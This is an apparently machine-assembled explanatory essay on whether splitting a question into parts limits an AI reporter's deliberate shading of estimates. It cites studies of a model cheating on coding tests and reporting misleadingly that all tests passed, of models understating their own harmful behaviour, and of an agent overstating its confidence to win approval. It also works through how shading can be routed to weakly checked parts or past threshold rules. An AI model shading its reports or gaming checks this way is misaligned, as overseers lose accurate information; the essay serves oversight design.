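# Does splitting a question into parts stop a strategic AI from shading its answer?

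## What shading is, and what splitting a question can change

People who supervise AI systems often need estimates that the system is best placed to give, such as how long a job will take, how sure it is of an answer, or how it would behave in an untested situation. The overseer (the person or system that asks for the estimate and acts on it) can ask for the whole estimate at once or use decomposition, which means asking several component questions and combining the answers by a stated rule. Decomposition reduces honest error in some forecasting tasks, but that doesn't show that it also works on a reporter (the person or AI that holds the information and gives the estimate) who gains from a wrong answer.

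Suppose an overseer asks a language model in how many of 1,000 upcoming programming tasks it would take a shortcut. The model's best estimate is 200, but it replies 190 because a lower figure will get it deployed with less supervision and its training has left it inclined towards answers that win approval. The model is shading its answer, which means deliberately moving an estimate in a direction it gains from. The overseer could instead ask about four shortcuts separately (editing a test, hard-coding the expected output, skipping a rare case, reporting unfinished work as done), count each task only under the first shortcut the model would take, and add up the four answers. The overseer could then check each answer separately, but the model could also shade each one.

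Models sometimes describe themselves as more scrupulous than they turn out to be. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, then set them small coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Two Claude models never cheated. After dropping a rule that the specification required, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that all five tests passed, which was true but omitted the dropped rule. Shading can also mislead by omission, without an outright falsehood.

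The result does not establish that GPT-5.6 shaded its answers to the dilemmas. Nobody asked it for an estimate, and nothing in the set-up rewarded a clean answer. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes, so some of the earlier cheating may have come from how they read the task.

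### Noise, motivated optimism and shading

Noise is error with no consistent direction, so a second answer, from the same reporter or another, may well err the other way. Motivated optimism skews answers in the favourable direction, but the reporter may believe every figure, whereas a reporter who shades knows that the figure is off.

The signed bias, which is the average of reported minus true values, shows the direction of a model's error. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used it, among other measures, to show that models understate their own harmful behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally sampled at least 30 answers per question. They split a model's error into squared bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned for longer.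 This method can isolate noise if the right answer is known, but it cannot distinguish motivated optimism from shading, because both are counted as bias.

The same difficulty has prolonged a debate over why cost forecasts for railways, roads and opera houses go wrong. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes into bad luck, delusion (sincere over-optimism) and deception (strategic misreporting), and concede that delusion and deception are often hard to tell apart in practice. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), both produce inaccurate forecasts and inflated benefit-cost ratios. Someone who has only the forecasts and the final bills therefore cannot tell which of the two was the cause.

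Telling deliberate slanting from sincere optimism requires evidence beyond the answers themselves, such as evidence about incentives or learning. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, while roads draw on block grants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 234 projects in which deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the roads. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) argues that optimism cannot be the main cause of the bias in the data, because sincere optimists would learn from their overruns and their forecasts would improve.

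Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, object that outcomes can be biased even when forecasts are not. Suppose forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Funders pick the projects that look cheapest for what they deliver, and a disproportionate share of those have underestimated costs. The chosen projects therefore tend to overrun, and stricter selection makes the overruns larger. Selection would also explain why overruns persist, since forecasters who are right on average have no systematic error to correct. Eliasson and Fosgerau don't deny that deception happens, but they argue that biased outcomes don't prove it. An overseer of AI could also mistake a selection effect for deception. Someone who asks ten models how often they cut corners and deploys the one with the lowest figure should expect that figure to be too low, even if all ten answered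 honestly.

An overseer can often read the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, but this is a limited safeguard against shading. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses and varied one sentence in the instructions about what the verdicts would lead to. In one comparison, a judge marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe when told of no consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would put the judged model in front of millions of users. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning, across 4,560 judgments, found no mention of the consequences. A judge reasoning about the stakes should have become stricter when told about the millions of users, so the researchers suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. That would make the effect closer to motivated optimism than to shading, but we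 can't tell which it is from the verdicts alone.

Training can produce such habits. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, use the psychological term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning that works towards an already favoured outcome, playing up the reasons for it and playing down the rest. They trained a small model to make one kind of choice and then instructed it to make the opposite one. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the instruction and gave plausible justifications for doing so. A transcript like this could faithfully record the model's reasoning and still mislead its reader.

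The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A penalty for exaggeration changes the behaviour of a reporter that knows it is exaggerating, but one that believes its figure has no reason to change it, at least until it learns the outcomes.

### What cancels and what adds up

The usual argument for splitting a question is that errors in the parts partly cancel. Suppose a total is the sum of ten estimates, each with an independent error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 10. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the total's error has a standard deviation of 10 times the square root of ten, or about 32. If the errors were all 10 in the same direction, the total would be off by 100.

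If the reporter now shades each component by 5, half the typical error, nobody looking at a single component would notice. But the ten shadings all point the same way, so they move the total by 50. With a hundred components, the noise in the total grows to 100 and the shading to 500. Adding components therefore shrinks the noise relative to the total but not the shading.

Noise cancels this well only when the errors are independent. If every pair of the ten errors has a correlation of 0.5, because the reporter has misjudged something that affects all of them, the standard deviation of the total is about 74. Honest error can then look much like a push in one direction. A single total is also weak evidence. Even if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, noise alone would produce a miss of 50 or more in the reporter's favour about 6% of the time. An overseer needs a run of cases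 with known outcomes to see the direction clearly.

### A small model of a reporter who pays for exaggeration

Cancellation therefore gives no reason to expect splitting to limit shading. If splitting does limit shading, it must do so through checks. A check is anything that leaves the reporter worse off for giving a false answer, such as a later outcome, an outside record, or a second reporter. The following model is this reference's own illustration and has no published source.

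The reporter gains *g* for each unit of exaggeration in the total, measured in the direction it prefers (downwards, in the programming example). For each answer, it expects a penalty of *c* times the square of the exaggeration in that answer, where *c* is how strict the check is. Because of the squaring, the penalty rises from almost nothing for a small exaggeration to a great deal for a large one.

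With one question, the reporter picks the exaggeration *e* that makes *ge* − *ce*² as large as possible. Each further unit brings in *g* and costs 2*ce*, so the reporter stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *g*/(2*c*). With *n* questions the same reasoning applies to each answer separately, and the exaggerations add up:

total shading = (*g*/2) × (1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂ + … + 1/*c*ₙ)

Splitting reduces shading only if the sum of the 1/*c*ᵢ is smaller than 1/*c*. Here are four cases with *g* = 2.

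| How the overseer asks | Strictness of the checks | Shading in each answer | Shading in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Four parts, checks no stricter than for the whole | 0.1 each | 10 each | 40 |
| Four parts, checks four times as strict | 0.4 each | 2.5 each | 10 |
| Three parts with good checks, one with a weak check | 1, 1, 1 and 0.05 | 1, 1, 1 and 20 | 23 |

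In the programming example, where the honest total is 200, the overseer would hear 190, 160, 190 and 177. Four equal parts need checks four times as strict to break even, and *n* equal parts need checks *n* times as strict. In the last row, three of the four checks are ten times as strict as the original, but the split still more than doubles the shading, because 20 of the 23 units come from the part with the weak check. In this model, a single part with a weaker check than the whole question had makes the split harmful, however good the other checks are.

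Squared costs of this kind are common in the theory of strategic reporting. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), for example, people who alter the facts on which an algorithm will judge them incur a separate squared cost for each fact they change. The same form also arises from a standard way of paying forecasters, the proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true probability maximises the expected payment. The best-known example, the Brier score, charges the forecaster the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

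If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *r*, the expected Brier charge is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't affect the second term, so misreporting raises the expected charge by (*r* − *p*)². This is the penalty in the model, with *c* set by the size of the payments.

Shading therefore lowers a reporter's expected score under a proper scoring rule, but a reporter with enough to gain from it will still shade. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. If the forecaster has a relative who owns the hall, an ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from overstating the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes an extra payment that offsets the forecaster's stake, but in general this guarantees truthful forecasts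 only if the mayor knows what that stake is.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies this to an AI agent that earns a proper score for its stated confidence and also gains from permission to act. In the paper's worked example, the overseer wants to approve any agent whose chance of success is at least 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 in units of the score. An agent whose chance is exactly 0.4 can claim 0.7 and break even, because overstating by 0.3 lowers its expected score by 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If the overseer approves only agents that report at least 0.7, exactly the right agents get through. But every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so anyone who takes that number at face value will overestimate those agents' chances of success.

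The illustration leaves out a good deal, and one of its assumptions changes the result. It assumes that the overseer drops the check on the total when splitting the question. If the overseer instead keeps the original check, with strictness 0.1, on the sum and adds checks on the parts, the reporter shades the total by 8 instead of 40 in the second row of the table, and by about 7 instead of 23 in the last row. Both are less than the 10 for the undivided question, and the same holds for any set of parts. The extra shading in the illustration therefore comes from replacing the check on the total with checks on the parts.

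The model also leaves out comparisons between answers, which might reveal that four figures are inconsistent. It assumes that the reporter knows its gain and every penalty exactly, and that the overseer never corrects for the shading. An overseer who knew *g* and each *c*ᵢ could calculate the exaggeration and subtract it. The outcome also depends on the shape of the penalty. If each unit of exaggeration carried the same penalty as the last, the reporter would exaggerate as much as it could wherever the gain exceeded the penalty and answer honestly everywhere else, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the weakest check.

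### Four things that differ from case to case

How hard each part is to check matters most in the model. Splitting can make checking easier because the same exaggeration is a larger percentage of a part than of the whole. An exaggeration of 10, for example, is 5% of a total of 200 but 20% of a component of 50. If the check responds to percentage error, a part one quarter the size of the whole has a penalty sixteen times as steep, and splitting into four cuts the shading in the table from 10 to 2.5. Checking against later outcomes works less well for small exaggerations. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflated probability grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

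Who splits the question affects where the checks are weak. A reporter that lists the components itself can put as much as possible under a heading nobody can verify, as a contractor might include a large line for contingencies in an estimate. An overseer who writes the list can leave such headings out, if they are recognisable in advance.

To shade its answer to a part, a model also has to know what the part is for. If it can't tell whether a high or a low answer serves it, its expected gain from shifting the answer is close to zero, and even a weak check is enough to deter it. An overseer can try to hide each part's purpose by using separate contexts, where a fresh copy of the model answers each part without seeing the original question or the other answers. But the purpose of some parts is clear from their wording alone, such as a question about how often a model fakes test results.

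The rule for recombining the answers determines how much each exaggeration moves the result. The table assumes that the overseer adds the answers. Suppose the overseer asks instead for the model's rate of corner-cutting on four equally common kinds of task and averages the four rates. A unit of exaggeration in one answer then moves the result by a quarter of a unit. With the original check on each answer, the reporter shades each by 2.5, so the average moves by 2.5, compared with 40 for the sum. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) gives a more general version, in which an agent's leverage over the outcome is the sum, across its reports, of each report's squared weight divided by the penalty for distorting it. An agent that has to give the same report everywhere has less leverage than one that can tailor each report, unless the ratio of weight to penalty is the same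 for every report, in which case their leverage is equal.

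## What splitting does for people with no reason to mislead

Splitting a question changes honest answers too. An overseer who doesn't know how it changes them may mistake the change for shading, or miss shading that the change hides. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how splitting affects honest answers, mostly by asking students to estimate quantities they didn't know.

### Guessing large numbers

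Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, such as the number of families in the United States and the pounds of tobacco the country produced in 1969. About half the students answered each question whole and the rest answered it in parts. The question about how many packs of Polaroid colour film were used in 1970 had six parts: the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of packs that were colour. Simple arithmetic turned the answers into a total. The people who wrote the parts did not know the true answers.

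The error was the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5. In the first group of students, splitting cut the median error from 103.2 to 2.1 for tobacco and from 21.1 to 2.1 for film. A later group gained much less on tobacco, where the error fell from 9.0 to 5.7. Splitting made almost no difference for the number of families, which most students could already estimate well. Across 13 comparisons, splitting did significantly better in nine and slightly worse in one.

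MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988 with 16 problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong later sorted those problems by the size of the true value and by how much people disagreed about it. For six large quantities with wide disagreement, including imported cars and cigarettes, splitting cut the median error from 99.3 to 3.0. For five smaller quantities with less disagreement, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, splitting raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3. These figures compare a group's average estimate with the truth. Averaging already removes most individual noise, so most of the error that splitting removed was shared across people.

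MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people and ten problems. They expected splitting to help when a number had seven or more digits and people were unsure about it.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error when asked whole | Error when asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
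| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
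| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Five of the ten differences are statistically significant: the gains on accidents, wheat, area and the coin, and the loss on Argentine immigrants.

In the two extreme cases, splitting the question removed a shared bias from one problem and created one in the other, although nobody had anything to gain from either bias. The middle half of the direct guesses at the country's area ran from about 10,000 to 2 million square miles, all too low. With the question split, the middle half ran from about 2.5 to 5.8 million, which includes the true area. For Argentine immigrants, the middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true figure of 2,800. With the question split, it ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, all too high. One of the parts was the US population, and the median estimate of that was off by a factor of about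 two.

Splitting helps most with very large numbers, probably because people have little feel for them. One of the 1975 questions was how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published article gave it as 66.5 billion, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

Splitting mainly prevented enormous misses and did not produce more close estimates. Over all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct estimates came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of the split ones. Both groups were overconfident. The direct group expected 38.9% of its answers to be that close, and the split group expected 32.6%.

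MacGregor and Armstrong say splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. The answer to each of these problems is a product of its parts, so errors compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, the total is 44% too high. A percentage error in one part also carries over in full to a product, but only partly to a sum. They advise comparing how much people's answers vary for the whole and for the parts, and asking for the whole if its answers vary less. An overseer could do this with repeated answers from a model, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that all the answers share.

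### Putting a probability together

Overseers often want a probability, such as the chance that a model's code will fail. They can split it by asking about a condition first. If *B* is the event that the task is unusually hard, then

P(failure) = P(*B*) × P(failure if *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(failure if not *B*)

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in a probability assembled from parts and compared it with the error of a direct answer. The result depends on the characteristics of the component estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose every probability a person states, direct or component, has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A task has a 0.5 chance of being hard, and the chance of failure is 0.8 on hard tasks and 0.2 on easy ones. If the errors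 are independent, the assembled probability has a standard deviation of about 0.094, slightly less than the direct answer's. If the overseer already knows how common hard tasks are, it falls to about 0.071. But if the person misjudges both failure rates by the same amount and must still estimate how common hard tasks are, it rises to about 0.117, which is worse than the direct answer.

Splitting did help in one set of experiments. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. They measured reliability by repeating the questionnaire and accuracy with a squared-error score. Probabilities calculated from conditional parts were more reliable and more accurate than those the students estimated directly, apparently because the arithmetic reduced random error and made extreme answers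 less common.

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no such gain when they asked people for ranges of possible values. For each of several almanac quantities, participants gave five points on the range, such as a value they were 99% sure the truth would not exceed. Some answered directly, some used the researchers' split and some split the question themselves. Neither kind of split significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the ranges (how often the truth fell where people said it would). Direct answers tended to be too low, while answers from both kinds of split tended to be too high. MacGregor and Armstrong add that these participants had rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole, so parts that feel easier to estimate do not guarantee a better total.

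These participants had no reason to mislead, but an overseer who asked one of them the question both whole and in parts would see the answer rise and might suspect a motive. A gap between a model's direct answer and the one assembled from its answers to the parts is therefore weak evidence of shading, unless the overseer knows how large the gap would be for an honest reporter.

### How the list itself creates bias

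Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains one source of such gaps. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description *A* has a support value *s*(*A*), the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of *A* rather than an alternative *B* is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose "natural causes" of death has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4. People then judge the probability of a natural death to be 6/10, or 60%. Replacing "natural causes" with "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" reminds people of specific illnesses and might raise the support to 9. The judged probability would then be 9/13, or 69%, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Listing kinds of unnatural death instead would lower the judged probability of a natural death. Tversky and Koehler's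 experiments confirmed both effects.

People might take a list as a hint that the listed causes are common. To remove that hint, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

This bias can hide shading from an overseer. The model in the earlier example would take a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 programming tasks. Suppose an honest reporter would say 200 when asked about shortcuts in general, but would give answers totaling 230 when asked about four kinds separately, because each question brings more cases to mind. A reporter that lowered those four answers by a total of 30 would also arrive at 200. The two methods would agree, and the overseer would wrongly take the agreement as a sign of honesty.

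A list can also lower the answer by leaving things out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be to blame. Some people saw a tree without several major branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the combined share of the missing branches. It rose by far less. Experienced garage mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing. Presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

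A catch-all question such as "any other shortcuts?" therefore does little to protect an overseer whose list is incomplete. Even an honest reporter will assign too little to it, making the total too low. A reporter that wants a low total can do the same on purpose, and the overseer can't tell the two apart from their answers alone. To measure the honest error, an overseer could borrow the fault-tree design, removing a known item from the list for some reporters and checking whether their catch-all answers rise by the amount that item received when it was listed. If a reporter with nothing to gain also fails this test, the shortfall isn't evidence of bad faith.

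The little evidence available does not show that asking reporters to write the list themselves helps. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who made their own splits of two problems with 11 who received ready-made ones. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant.

Overseers can also check an answer by splitting the question themselves. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to split questions that ask for a numerical estimate. People learned to make complete and useful splits, but wrong facts in the parts could seriously bias their estimates. An overseer who relies on the reporter for those facts runs the same risk.

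### Sales forecasts from 6,594 firms

Business owners know far more about their own sales than students know about tobacco, but they also forecast badly. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, surveyed 6,594 US firms in ten waves between 2019 and 2024. Owners forecast how much revenue a large payments company would process for them in the next quarter, and its records later supplied the true figure. Only 18% of forecasts came within 10% of that figure. On average the forecasts were 16% too optimistic, and owners acted as if the variance of the outcome were about half its true size.

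Four randomised trials tested possible remedies. In the first, some owners saw a dashboard of their recent revenue before forecasting. This reduced both their bias and their overconfidence, and raised the share who came within 10% of the true figure by about two percentage points. In the second, the researchers offered different rewards, up to $400, for coming within 10%. The top reward cut average optimism by about three quarters, but each extra $100 raised the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Much of the inaccuracy came from errors that differed from firm to firm, so the average bias could shrink a great deal while most forecasts stayed wrong. Similarly, a group of AI models could have an average signed bias near zero even if individual models were heavily biased.

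The other two trials had no measurable effect. One gave owners up to ten practice cases about a hypothetical business, and the other asked them to consider different scenarios before forecasting. The scenario exercise comes closest to splitting, but the owners did not calculate their forecasts from the scenarios. No improvement from any of the four trials lasted into later waves.

Bloom and colleagues infer from the effect of the rewards that owners are aware of some of their optimism, and suggest that owners may keep it up to motivate themselves, their employees or investors. That part of the error behaves like shading, since it shrinks when accuracy is rewarded. By contrast, one group of students in the 1975 experiment competed for prizes of $15, $10 and $5, and Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that the prizes improved accuracy. The prizes were small, but the students also had no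 reason to favour a particular answer.

### Subquestions for language models

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried a form of splitting on AI forecasters, using 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the original question, given all of this material. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only GPT-5's research on the original question.

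The gain is modest and somewhat uncertain. The version with subquestions came out ahead in 94.4% of samples when the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions. The penalty for poor calibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, so the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. But the forecasts became worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The score for this fell from 0.091 to 0.083, which cancelled nearly half of the gain from better calibration.

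Splitting may not explain all of the improvement. The subquestions led to extra research, which the agents did two days after researching the original questions. Experiments on people have a similar problem. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review that found few comparisons between split forecasts and a control group forecasting the whole. A commenter on the post points out that asking people for parts also makes them think for longer. Gemini also combined the subforecasts using its own judgement rather than a fixed rule. If an overseer used this method on a model with a motive to mislead, the model could still shade the final answer, whatever the subforecasts were.

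None of these studies tested a reporter who was rewarded for a particular answer. The accuracy measure in the 1975 experiment treated high and low errors alike, so a student gained nothing by biasing an estimate in either direction. The business owners may have had private reasons for optimism, but the survey paid them a flat fee whatever they forecast and a bonus only for accuracy. A student with a reason to want a high figure for Polaroid film could have raised the total by almost 80% by moving each of the six parts 10% in the right direction. The experiment gave students no such reason, so it doesn't show whether they would have done this.

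## Business forecasts by people who gain from optimism

Unlike those students, people who forecast for a company often gain from a high answer. Sales managers want the factory to make plenty of what they sell, while production managers want to keep stocks and costs low. A high sales forecast helps the sales managers get the output they want.

Two studies of people with a stake in the outcome had different results. In a laboratory experiment, forecasting in parts raised optimism more among people with performance pay than among people without it. After a chemicals manufacturer split its sales forecasting form, its forecasts became less inflated, except for the products whose forecasts managers had most reason to exaggerate.

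### Splitting with and without performance pay

Chen, Rennekamp and Zhou (2015), in *The effects of forecast type and performance-based incentives*, compared four groups of participants, who forecast either a whole or its parts, with or without performance-based pay. The task was a test like the SAT, an American college entrance exam, rather than a simulated business. Splitting the forecast improved accuracy more without performance-based pay, and raised optimism more with it.

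Both results compare the effect of splitting on people with performance pay with its effect on people without it. Suppose people who forecast the whole are too high by 2 points without performance pay and by 4 points with it, and splitting raises these figures to 3 and 8. Splitting then adds 1 point without performance pay and 4 points with it, and the experiment tests the difference between those increases. The accuracy result therefore doesn't imply that splitting made people with performance pay less accurate, because it may have improved their accuracy too, but by less.

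The usual explanation is motivated reasoning. Splitting a problem lets people examine each part more closely, which helps if they weigh the evidence impartially. But each extra part also gives someone who hopes for a good result another chance to put too much weight on encouraging evidence.

Chen and colleagues present their findings as evidence of unintentional biases. Performance pay gives people a reason to want a good result but does not itself reward a high forecast, so the experiment concerns motivated optimism and is not direct evidence about shading. In a published *Discussion*, Hales (2015) also treats motivated reasoning as one of the paper's central themes, and suggests studying the economics of splitting as well as the psychology. The economic question is what a reporter does when the forecast itself brings a reward.

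Wanting an outcome can be enough to shift a forecast toward it. In an experiment reported in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), people studied a chart of an asset's past prices and predicted a later price. They earned a bonus for accuracy and a separate award that rose with the price for some people and fell with it for others. The award did not depend on the prediction, so nobody gained by exaggerating. People who gained from a high price even had a reason to predict a low one, because the accuracy bonus would then offset some of their loss if the price fell. They still predicted significantly higher prices than people who gained from a low price.

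Paying more for accuracy did not reduce this bias, but it did reduce optimism among the business owners Bloom and colleagues surveyed. An overseer could use this contrast as a rough test of whether a bias is deliberate. Chen and colleagues did not include this test, since they varied the form of the forecast and whether there was performance pay, but not the reward for accuracy.

*Unpacking analyst forecast bias* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to business practice, in which 97 financial analysts forecast the annual earnings per share of an invented hotel company. The researchers told some analysts that their own last rating of the share was "strong buy" and told others that it was "neutral". After making a preliminary forecast, every analyst read four announcements from the company's management, in random order. Some revised their forecast after each announcement,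 and others revised once, after reading all four. Revising after each announcement led to higher forecasts than revising once among the "strong buy" analysts, but made no significant difference among the "neutral" analysts.

This result fits the motivated reasoning explanation, but the analysts revised a single figure several times instead of estimating separate components, so the number of revisions may explain the result rather than splitting. The company was also invented, so there were no true earnings to compare with the forecasts, and as Gong and colleagues point out, a higher forecast is not necessarily biased. The analysts received a $10 coupon whatever they forecast, so here too they had no financial reason to shade their answers.

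### The new form at the chemicals manufacturer

Sales managers have a reason to forecast optimistically. In *The Folly of Forecasting*, Brüggen, Grabner and Sedatole (2021) used internal data from an agricultural chemicals manufacturer to compare forecasts before and after the company introduced a form that split each forecast into parts. Demand for its products changed with the weather, pests and commodity prices. Forecasting errors were especially disruptive because many products shared a small group of active ingredients that took a long time to obtain.

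The researchers describe the new form in Strategic Finance, a magazine for finance professionals. It worked as follows for each product:

1. The sales manager forecast the sales that were fairly predictable, such as repeat orders.
2. The manager listed each outside event that could change demand, such as unusual weather or a move by a competitor.
3. For each event, the manager stated how probable it was, when it would happen, whether it would raise or lower sales, and by how much.
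4. Events that the manager judged 90% probable went into the official forecast.
5. Events with a probability between 60% and 90% stayed out of the production plans, but production planners could see them in the reporting tool.

After the change, the average size of forecast errors (ignoring direction) and the stock of finished goods both fell. The researchers found this benefit only for products that were harder to forecast. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, but costly last-minute changes to production plans did not. The researchers infer that the factory was now postponing the last steps of manufacturing and packaging until it knew more about demand. That makes the parts useful to planners even if managers are no more honest than before, because a planner who sees a possible extra order can prepare for it without finishing goods that may never sell.

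Positive bias, the tendency to forecast more than the company then sold, also fell, except for products that were short of production resources. The researchers' account in Strategic Finance gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it doesn't show how much exaggeration remained.

Scarcity gives managers a strong reason to exaggerate. Planners at this company had to divide some active ingredients among products. Suppose two managers each need 100 units, only 150 are available, and planners divide them in proportion to the forecasts. If both managers are honest, each gets 75. If one forecasts 150, that manager gets 90 and the other gets 60. If both forecast 150, each gets 75 again, but both forecasts are now 50% too high, and a manager who returned to an honest forecast alone would get only 60.

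Brüggen and colleagues conclude that splitting alone cannot overcome such a strong incentive. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* likewise describes these as the products where the desire to bias the forecast is greatest. But the researchers inferred this desire from the scarcity, which could produce the same result in another way. If a company can make only 700 units of a product and customers want 1,000, an honest forecast of 1,000 will look 300 too high against sales. Unless measured demand included orders the company could not fill, some of the bias remaining for these products may not have been exaggeration.

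The penalty model from the first section gives another reason for caution, because in that model making the check twice as strict halves the shading, however strong the motive. If the new form had made exaggeration riskier for every product, bias should have fallen for the scarce ones too, though from a higher starting point. It didn't fall, which suggests that the check didn't become stricter for those products, that the motive grew at the same time, or that the penalty didn't rise with the square of the exaggeration.

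### How to shade the new form

The 90% rule gives the manager a way to shade the forecast that a single total does not. The table shows an invented product. The third column lists the probabilities the manager privately believes, and in the last column the manager reports one event as 90% probable instead of 85%.

| Source of demand | Effect on sales, in units | Manager's true belief | Share of expected sales | Official forecast, honest | Official forecast, shaded |
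|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat orders | 1,000 | Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pest outbreak | +100 | 90% | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| A rival runs out of stock | +200 | 85% | 170 | 0 | 200 |
| Drought | −150 | 70% | −105 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1,155 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

Moving one probability by five percentage points adds 200 units to the official forecast. If the company had instead multiplied each effect by its probability and added up the results, the same change would have added 10 units, so the company's rule for combining the answers makes this shading move the forecast 20 times as far.

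The rule gives the full reward for a lie this small, which is almost impossible to detect from later outcomes. Suppose a manager regularly reports 85% events as 90% events. Out of 144 such events, about 122 will happen, compared with about 130 if the true probability were 90%. Chance alone typically moves the count by three or four, so the shortfall is only about twice the usual variation. If the manager reported 70% events as 90% events, about nine events would be enough to give equally strong evidence.

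An overseer could instead look for clustering at the threshold. If managers raise their estimates to reach 90%, the records will contain many events at exactly 90% and few just below it. Clustering would not prove shading, since people also like round numbers, but a company could lower the threshold to 80% for a while and see whether the cluster moves too.

Multiplying effects by probabilities removes the jump, but the manager can still shade the forecast in other ways. The manager could raise the estimated effect of the rival's shortage from 200 units to 250. Planners can find out whether the rival ran out of stock, but the number of extra sales that resulted is harder to measure. If the rival doesn't run out, nobody learns whether 250 was reasonable. The manager could also leave the drought off the list, or bring forward the expected date of a favourable event so that it falls within the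 current plan.

A manager can also avoid stating a probability by counting the 200 units among the repeat orders. The official forecast is still 1,300, but planners see no event to question. However, an unusual jump in repeat orders would stand out against past sales. Predictable demand is easier to check than uncertain events in this form, so a manager who thinks about checks will put the exaggeration in the events. Tax returns provide evidence that people do move misreporting to less closely checked lines.

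### An earlier analysis found the opposite

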